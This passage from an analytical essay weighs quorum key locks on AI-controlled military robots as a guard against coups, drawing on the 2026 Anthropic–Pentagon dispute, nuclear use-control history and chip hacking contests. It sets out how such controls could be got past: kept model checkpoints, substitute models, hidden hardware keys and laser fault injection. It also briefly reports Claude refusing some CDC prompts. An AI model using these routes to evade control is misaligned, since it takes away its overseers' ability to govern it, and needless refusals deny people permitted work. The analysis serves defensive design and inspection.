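| One notary | 5% | 0.02% |
| Another group, three-of-five | 0.12% | 0.0004% |
| Another group, five-of-seven | 0.0012% | 0.0014% |

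Adding a second five-of-seven group for recovery doubles the risk of misuse and makes a permanent lockout about 270 times less likely. The gain depends on the two groups sharing no members, offices or appointing authority. If the president appoints the recovery group, he does not need the original seven holders to unlock the system.

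## Why armed forces and governments object to keys they do not control

The rules for replacing holders matter only if a government first accepts the lock, and most armed forces would advise it to refuse.

### The case against an outside key

An enemy could stop all 2,000 robots by keeping three of the seven holders from answering, and a bribe, a kidnapping or a cut cable might be enough. Holders can also stop the force for their own reasons. A supplier might withhold its share in a quarrel over payment, and an opposition politician might withhold theirs to win a vote on the budget. If the law lets holders refuse, the army cannot simply arrest them.

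War also makes holders harder to reach. If bombing and jamming raised each holder's chance of being unavailable from 5% to 30%, the first attempt at a renewal would fail 35% of the time instead of 0.38%. The generals who resisted Kennedy's nuclear locks in the 1960s similarly feared that a weapon would fail when they most needed it.

Governments would still object on grounds of sovereignty even if every holder were safe and honest. A state that needs other people's consent to use its army no longer decides alone whether to defend itself. Its rivals would try to win over the holders, and its allies might doubt its promises of help. In a democracy, the key holders would also share in that decision without having been elected. Making them more independent strengthens this objection, because voters cannot remove a holder whom their government cannot dismiss.

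### What Anthropic and the Defense Department wanted

American officials made similar arguments in 2026 against a much weaker restriction, a clause in a contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

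Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The court later pointed out that Hegseth was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in the first threat and as essential in the second.

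On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The department denied wanting either of the disputed uses, so the quarrel was mainly about who would have the final say. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the department's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

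The closest thing to an outside key in the dispute was an instruction that Under Secretary Emil Michael described. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. Even so, a commander facing an incoming missile cannot wait for a company to answer the phone, and a quorum that had to approve each use would also make him wait.

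### Whether the company could switch Claude off

Michael's four-page memorandum, which contained the government's whole justification, warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, was that it had no technical means of doing so:

- Anthropic supplies the model to the department or a main contractor, and from then on cannot access it, alter it or shut it down.
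- A deployed model does not change by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use.
- Anthropic cannot see what the department asks Claude.
- The government version includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. According to press reports that CIGI cites, its own forces had relied on Claude for operations in Iran within hours of the ban.

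A supplier can still limit a model before delivery by training it to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. This training gives the supplier no key with which to withdraw the model in a crisis, but anyone who has the weights can try to train the refusals away.

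### How the courts ruled

The department had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, so Anthropic challenged the labels in two courts. The judges disagreed about whether a supplier's openly stated restrictions can make it a security risk.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
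| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Influence over Claude | None after deployment | Through training and possible updates |
| Winner | Anthropic | The government, by two votes to one |

The California judge also found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Washington judges said they had "no reason to doubt" that the company acted with "noble intentions", but that the law depends on its actions, not its motives.

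The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could, in theory, supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

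The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

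An administration that fought this hard over a contract clause would probably fight harder over a key that could stop its weapons. But it was objecting to a private company, so the dispute is weaker evidence of how a government would treat judges or legislators who held keys under a law its own parliament had passed.

### The argument for replaceable models

The dispute prompted Wei and Shu (2026) to set out the sovereignty objection as a design principle in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They define decision sovereignty as a state's or military institution's control over which AI outputs may inform which actions, which model handles each task, when models change, what the system refuses to do, what it records, and who gives final approval.

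A supplier can weaken this control without meaning harm. It may build in refusals, change the model, threaten to withdraw it or keep its workings hidden. An army that relies on one model may also gradually adapt its habits to that model's limits. Wei and Shu would therefore limit commercial models to analysis. State-owned software would apply the rules, send recommendations to human reviewers and keep the records. If a supplier withdrew, the state would switch to another model or a simpler fallback. They suggest asking whether a mission that uses any such system could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

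Wei and Shu offer a conceptual argument without experiments. It is persuasive about suppliers, because an army with a second model has little to fear from losing the first. But they treat the state as a single actor. A ruler who commanded the state-owned software would control all six things by himself, and could delete the software check that requires final human approval.

Replaceability also makes a lock on one model useless, because robots that accept any model can run a different one if its key is withheld. A state that wants both replaceable suppliers and protection against a coup has to let the quorum control which software the chips will start. The state could then change suppliers, and no supplier would hold a key.

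A force that needs five of its seven key holders to agree keeps running if one or two refuse, but stops if three do. Wei and Shu call a system "strategically brittle" if it stops whenever a model is unavailable and has no replacement. A fallback that the key holders did not control would remove this brittleness, but it would also let the force run without their agreement.

### What US policy requires

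Current US policy requires human judgement, but not consent from anyone outside the chain of command. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as Burak Oktenli explains in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. It also requires legal reviews and realistic testing. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits of time and place should end it or request an operator's input.

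The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to review certain kinds before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review, but not the legal one, when the military need is urgent. A quorum of officials inside the department could fit these rules, but one that included a court or a company would fit badly with Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, which requires an "any lawful use" clause in the department's AI contracts.

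### Suspected switches in aircraft and chips

Governments that buy foreign weapons worry about switches that the seller has not disclosed. In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it, and European politicians began to ask whether Washington could also disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to their countries. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted Denmark's purchase. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied that there was no kill switch. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, said it gave customers everything they needed to sustain the aircraft.

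The denials may well be true, but the buyers still depend on American spare parts, software updates and data about enemy radars. Cutting off that support takes effect slowly. Iran kept some of its American F-14 fighters flying for decades after the 1979 revolution ended American help. A 30-day lease would have grounded them within a month, so an outside key gives its holder much more power than a supplier of parts has.

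Suppliers sometimes restrict weapons secretly. In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had modified the rocket launchers it gave Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles. The supplier built in this limit before delivery, as an AI developer does when it trains a model to refuse some requests.

AI chips caused a similar dispute. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. American legislators had recently proposed making exported AI chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches and opposed adding any, arguing that hackers and hostile states would exploit them. Splitting the key weakens that argument, because a hacker would have to steal several shares to gain control, but a flaw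 in the chip's signature check would still let a hacker bypass the lock.

### Keeping every key at home

A government that fears foreign control can appoint only its own citizens as key holders, such as judges, legislators and officers, so that no other state could refuse consent. But one police force could then arrest all seven holders in a night, and a ruler who controlled the courts could do it legally, whereas foreign holders would be out of his reach.

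A state cannot keep full control of its force and also let foreign key holders check its ruler, even if it gives foreigners only a few keys. In a five-of-seven lock with two foreign holders, the five domestic holders can run the force alone, so the foreigners can't stop a ruler who controls all five. With three foreign holders, the ruler needs at least one of them, but the three together can shut down the country's defence. The same is true for any numbers, because outsiders can block a k-of-n lock only if there are fewer than k insiders, which is also the only case in which the insiders need them.

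A legislature that can stop a ruler's coup by withholding its keys can also stop his defence against an invasion, and the same is true of any other group of key holders. Giving the keys to domestic holders makes the veto more legitimate but no weaker.

Many countries would also have to buy the chips abroad. Even if they held every key share themselves, the foreign factory might have built the chips to accept another key.

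### Leases that outlast a crisis

A longer lease protects the force if the holders are killed or cut off. Suppose they approve 90 days at a time and renew every 30 days. If an enemy killed three holders, the robots could still run for at least 60 days, which would give a separate recovery group time to act.

A ruler would have the same 60 days. The Soviet coup of 1991 lasted three days, so a lease this long could not stop an attempt like that. It would help against a slower takeover, in which the ruler needed the force month after month to keep power.

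A lease long enough to rule out military disruption might give up even that. The Pentagon allowed itself six months to remove Claude from its systems. An army that wanted time to replace a model after the key holders refused to renew its lease might also ask for six months, and a ruler could use that time to replace the model or the chips.

### Locking only some uses

The quorum could instead control only new deployments and updates, while weapons already in service keep their keys permanently. This addresses the generals' main fear, because existing defences would keep working. But a ruler attempting a coup would still have every weapon already in service. If 600 of the 2,000 robots guarded the border without a lease, he would have 30% of the force, three times the share Davidson thought enough for a coup. The holders' power would grow slowly, as the old model became outdated. Anthropic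 had roughly this kind of influence over the Pentagon, since it could refuse only the next version, and the appeals court still counted that as a risk.

A lock that blocks only domestic use fits the purpose better, but it works only if the robot can determine its location. If the robot relies on satellite navigation, its owner can feed it false signals that show it at the border when it is on a city street. If the designer makes it lock whenever it can't confirm its position, an enemy can disable the border defence by jamming the signals.

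Exempting some types of machine from the lease works better than exempting some places. A fixed battery that shoots down missiles is little use against a crowd, so it could run without a lease, while machines that can enter a city would need one. The two kinds should run different models under different keys, or a ruler could take the readable weights from a battery and use them in a patrol robot. This arrangement gives up less protection than the others, though a plotter could still use the batteries against aircraft sent to stop him.

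The fallback for an expired lease could also let a robot do more than drive back to its depot. Oktenli similarly proposes that weapons whose sensors or links fail should lose permission to attack but still be able to navigate, follow a target or relay data. Under his proposal, permission would disappear at once and return only after the evidence had stayed good for some time, so that an enemy could not restore it too early by briefly pausing the jamming. He accepts that enemies will jam such weapons to create a safe area, but argues that letting a weapon keep full permission when its information is bad means treating uncertainty as approval to fire.

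In a quorum lock, the gun would need its own key, and the robots would still be useful to a ruler after that key expired. They could film a demonstration, identify the people in it and block the streets around parliament.

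## Testing whether the lock holds: a worked inspection

A government that claims to have locked its robots may be mistaken or lying, and its generals may prefer a lock that doesn't work. Suppose that parliament sends an inspector to examine the 2,000 patrol robots. He brings his own engineers, may choose any robot, and can read the records of the company that trained the model. He runs seven tests in this order:

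| Test | Result that fails the design | Can anyone repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the approval step on a test robot | The robot still patrols or fires | Only for the next model, because every robot has held readable weights |
| List the readable copies of the weights | A copy that nobody can account for | Only with a newly trained model |
| Trace who could have kept the key | One person or machine once had the whole key, the data key or five shares | With a new key and a new model, and perhaps new chips |
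| Find every other key the hardware accepts | A start-up, repair or recovery key outside the quorum's control | Yes, if the chip can revoke it; otherwise only with new chips |
| Check who appoints the holders | One person can fill or command five seats | Yes, by changing the law and resharing the key |
| Stage a refusal and a loss of contact | Robots run past the expiry date, or won't restart when five holders approve | Usually, with new firmware |
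| Look for a substitute model | Another model does the job and the chips accept it | Only if the chips can require the quorum's signature |

### Starting a robot without approval

The engineers switch a robot off so that no key remains in its memory. They remove the request for a key from its software, make every check return "yes" and start the robot. If the lock works, the robot cannot run the model. They then ask five holders to approve the same robot and confirm that it runs the model, because a broken robot would also have failed the first test. A demonstration by the manufacturer is poor evidence, since the manufacturer would choose both the robot and the software.

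One locked robot is also weak evidence about the other 1,999. If a plotter had left 200 robots unlocked, the 10% that Davidson thought enough for a coup, a random sample of 44 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If he had left only 20 unlocked, the chance would fall to 36%. The inspector should draw the sample from the factory's production records, because the government's list may leave some robots out.

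Robots in assembly halls and repair depots need checking too. The Department of Energy's order *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), which covers the agency that builds American warheads, requires protections to work from as early in assembly to as late in dismantling as practicable.

### Tracing copies and keys

To find readable copies, the inspector starts with the training records. If the training run saved 240 checkpoints, he needs a deletion record or an encrypted file for each. He also accounts for copies made during testing, fine-tuning, backups and crash dumps, and compares all these records with storage logs. The design fails if any copy is unaccounted for. Complete records don't prove that it passes, because an engineer may have copied a checkpoint to a disk without leaving a trace. Fine-tuning the model afterwards would not fix the leak, since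 the leaked copy could still do most of what the new version does.

He looks for evidence that seven separate devices took part in creating the key and that no machine ever held five shares. He recalculates the public key from the holders' published commitments and checks that the engineers used this key to wrap the data key. Refreshing the shares cannot fix a flaw in the key's creation, because the key stays the same.

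The engineer who encrypted the weights is easy to overlook. He generated the data key, which is only 32 bytes long, and could have written it on paper. With the key and the ciphertext from any robot, he could decrypt the model without the holders' agreement. An enclave that generates the data key and encrypts the weights itself would prevent this.

A robot contains several computers, so the inspector reads the fuses in the main chip and in the controllers for the motors, radio and gun, and compares the key hashes with the holders' published list. His engineers also try to get past the lock through the repair mode, the debugging port and software signed with the chip supplier's test keys. The Department of Energy similarly requires routine checks that the control devices in nuclear weapons "have not been altered", and protection against parts with malicious content that could override them.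 The inspector's electronic tests would not reveal a key hidden in the circuits, so a laboratory also has to take some chips apart and compare them with the design.

### Testing the people and the lease

For each seat, the inspector asks who appoints the holder, who can dismiss him and who pays him. He uses the answers to work out the fewest people who could together control five seats. He also asks each holder to unlock his own device, because a holder who has to call his ministry for the PIN doesn't control his share.

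The engineers can check the threshold without exposing the model. They wrap a meaningless test key under the quorum's public key and ask all seven holders for partial decryptions. They then try every combination of four and of five partial decryptions. All 35 groups of four must fail to recover the test key, and all 21 groups of five must succeed.

To test a refusal, the holders put 20 robots on a one-day lease, and three holders decline to renew it. The engineers disconnect another 20 robots from the network and set their clocks back. Both batches must stop on time and restart once five holders approve. The inspector should also watch the staff, because if a technician restarts a stopped robot with a maintenance laptop, the search for other keys was incomplete.

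The Department of Energy tells its reviewers to look for both "deliberate unauthorized use" and "denial of authorized use". A lock that never opened would pass an inspection that checked only for unauthorized use.

### Looking for a substitute

The engineers next load other models onto a test robot and run each through the same exercises. These include public models, models the government already owns, and versions of the robots' own model from before the lock. The inspector should judge the results by what a plotter would need the robots to do, which may be easier than police work. For example, a robot may be able to close a bridge without telling a farmer from a soldier, as a patrol robot must.

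Suppose the locked model completes 95 of 100 exercises and a public one completes 70. If those 70 include closing bridges and surrounding buildings, the lock on the weights gives little protection against a coup, because the plotters could use the public model instead. Stronger encryption would not help. The chips have to reject the public model, and their version counters have to block older releases.

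A plotter could use people with remote controls instead, but they would be less useful to him. With one operator for each robot, he would need 2,000 people, any of whom could refuse.

### The easiest route sets the strength

An attacker needs only one way round the quorum. If each of seven key holders independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least five are corrupt, enough to unlock the system, is 0.0006%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineer kept an unencrypted checkpoint. That figure is illustrative, because nobody has measured it, but ten engineers who each independently had a 1% chance of keeping one would give about 9.6%.

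| Arrangement | Enough corrupt holders | Kept checkpoint | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-of-seven | 0.0006% | 10% | 10.0005% |
| Six-of-seven | 0.00001% | 10% | 10.00001% |
| Three-of-five | 0.12% | 10% | 10.10% |
| Five-of-seven, with only two engineers near the weights | 0.0006% | 2% | 2% |

Adding a sixth signature barely changes the total risk, but reducing the number of engineers with access from ten to two cuts it by about four-fifths.

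If the chips start only software that the quorum has signed, the engineer must get past that check as well as have a copy. If he had a 20% chance of doing so, the combined risk would be 2%, still about 3,300 times the risk of five corrupt holders. The two chances may not be independent, since an engineer who worked on the model might also know a flaw in the chip.

No inspector could confirm a figure as small as 0.0006% by testing. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, a report to the House Armed Services Committee, the physicists Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) similarly called it physically impossible to confirm that warheads met their one-in-a-million targets in every contingency. They recommended finding the largest risks and removing them. The inspector should likewise use his estimates to decide what to repair first.

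### Independent assessment of nuclear weapons

American nuclear weapons receive more thorough inspection than any comparable system. Sandia National Laboratories, which developed the strong link, has its own department for independent safety assessment. A timeline in its *Surety Assessment, Engineering & Analysis* (2014) appears to date safety assessment to 1968 and use-control assessment to 1992, thirty years after Kennedy ordered the locks.

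The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* also requires the head of each weapons laboratory to appoint a "red team", with experts from the other two laboratories, to challenge the laboratory's yearly findings. The government may add a team from a rival laboratory to repeat the calculations and run its own experiments. The duty covers safety, reliability, performance and military effectiveness, but does not explicitly include use control. The Department of Energy's order partly fills that gap by requiring audits based on independent reviews.

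Outside reviewers have found serious faults in nuclear weapons. Drell and colleagues reported that new three-dimensional computer models showed a greater risk of accidental detonation in some warheads than previously believed. They were satisfied with the locks on Air Force weapons. But Navy submarine crews, though required to wait for an outside order, needed no outside information to make a missile launch physically possible. The equivalent fault in a quorum lock would be a system that can run without the key holders' agreement.

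The Navy had closed this gap by 1997, after an independent committee chaired by former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick considered coded locks for weapons at sea, according to the *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit.

Finding a fault does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. Drell and colleagues describe repeated warnings from 1974 on about a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. The Air Force took it off alert in June 1990, after the concerns had become public. An inspector of quorum locks would therefore need the right to publish at least the verdict, or to report it to someone the ruler does not control.

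Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn from these assessments. Large parts of the 1992 report are still classified, and a Department of Energy (2010) order restricts some weapon data to people with a verified need to know. A more recent review may be a better model for a quorum lock. According to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, Congress required the defense secretary to commission an independent review of nuclear weapons, and the review ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress. But the secretary chartered that review, and a ruler who wanted to hide a fault would also charter the review.

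### Certificates for cryptographic devices

The key holders' devices could be certified under the NIST programme that US and Canadian agencies use when they buy cryptographic modules, the devices or programs that store keys and encrypt data. NIST planned to restrict modules certified under its older standard, FIPS 140-2, to existing systems after 21 September 2026, so new devices should meet the newer one, FIPS 140-3. According to the security company Encryption Consulting, the higher levels of FIPS 140-3 add tests for attacks that do not require opening the device, such as measuring its power use.

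A certificate is good evidence that a laboratory tested a particular device against a published list of requirements, but weaker evidence that nobody can break the device. In 2024 researchers disclosed EUCLEAK, a flaw in the cryptographic software of Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips. Someone with physical access to a device could use it to recover a signing key. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest level. Heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's information security office apparently had the flaw and needed recertification with updated software.

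The inspector should therefore check that each holder's device runs the certified version and that nobody has since found a flaw in it. Even a sound certificate covers only the device, not who appoints the holder or whether an engineer kept a checkpoint.

### Public contests

Contests let strangers attack a chip with methods that its designers may not have considered. Nobody won Raspberry Pi's first contest for the RP2350 within its original one-month deadline, but an inspector who had passed the chip on that basis would have been wrong. Four attacks won after the company extended the deadline to the end of the year and doubled the $10,000 prize. Raspberry Pi said two of them had no fix for chips already sold.

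Raspberry Pi then released a revised chip, which Ledger Donjon, the security research team of the crypto-wallet maker Ledger, also broke. *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes how the team located a control register by the faint light it gave off, then used laser pulses to restore a debugging function that was supposed to be permanently disabled. This let them read a secret from the chip's one-time memory. The attack required physical access, partial destruction of the chip's packaging, and about $250,000 of laboratory equipment. A ruler who used such equipment on 200 robots would pay about $1,250 per robot, plus labour.

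A second contest concerns the RP2350's encrypted firmware, which the chip decrypts with AES, a standard cipher. An attacker who records the chip's power use hundreds of thousands of times might be able to work out the key. Almost six months after the contest began in July 2025, nobody had won. Raspberry Pi then switched off one of the chip's defences to make the attack easier and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026 (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, 2026). The prize stayed at $20,000, which one reader called far too low to attract people with the necessary skills.

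A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an unclaimed prize shows only that nobody who tried chose to report a success for that amount of money. A state could spend far more and would not report what it found. Attacks also become easier with time. In 2026 a hobbyist finished modifying an Xbox 360 that he had failed to modify in 2017, using a $4 microcontroller as the programming tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modder finishes nine-year Xbox 360 voltage glitch mod with a $4 microcontroller* (2026). He still needed a separate chip to disrupt the processor. So a lock on robots that will serve for twenty years needs new tests throughout that time.

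### Scoring three designs

The inspector can now compare three complete designs. Each has the same seven holders, and several independent institutions appoint them.

- Software flag: the robots store readable weights, and their software checks for five approvals before they move.
- Rebuilt key: the robots store encrypted weights. A dealer split the private key among the holders, and an enclave rebuilds it for each release.
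- Threshold design: the holders created the key jointly, and the enclave receives only partial decryptions. The chips store their firmware encrypted and start it only if five holders have signed it. All fine-tuning takes place in an enclave.

| Test | Software flag | Rebuilt key | Threshold design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the approval step | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Readable copies | Fails: one in every robot | Uncertain: training and every fine-tuning leave copies | Uncertain: only the original training and testing leave copies |
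| Key creation | No key to check | Fails: the dealer could have kept it | Passes, if an enclave also made the data key |
| Other keys | Fails: the owner can install his own software | Fails: the chip starts other software, though the holders won't release a key to it | Passes, if the factory's keys are disabled |
| Appointments | Passes, but the owner can ignore the holders | Passes | Passes |
| Refusal and lost contact | Fails once someone deletes the check | Passes, unless someone has copied the private key | Passes, unless someone has copied the data key or weights |
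| Substitute model | Fails | Fails | Passes, unless the owner defeats the chips' start-up check |

Counting how many tests the lock passes would be misleading, because a ruler needs only one failure to get around it. The software flag stops little besides honest mistakes. The rebuilt key protects the weights from an outside thief, but a ruler who has an adequate substitute model can load that model the same day. If he has no substitute, he can look for the dealer's copy of the key.

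In the threshold design, a ruler needs both readable weights and a way past the chips' signature check to bypass the lock. On the illustrative figures, the route through a kept checkpoint has a 2% chance of success. The ruler could also read the weights out of an unlocked robot, and no inspector can rule this out for a machine that its owner can take apart. This design is the strongest of the three and the hardest to build.

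Encrypting the firmware also makes inspection harder, because it hides the code from the inspector as well as from an owner looking for flaws. The inspector needs the source code so that his engineers can build the firmware and compare its hash with the one the robots attest. If the supplier refuses to hand it over, the inspector should fail the design on the test for other keys, since a back door in the firmware would be as useful to a ruler as a spare key.
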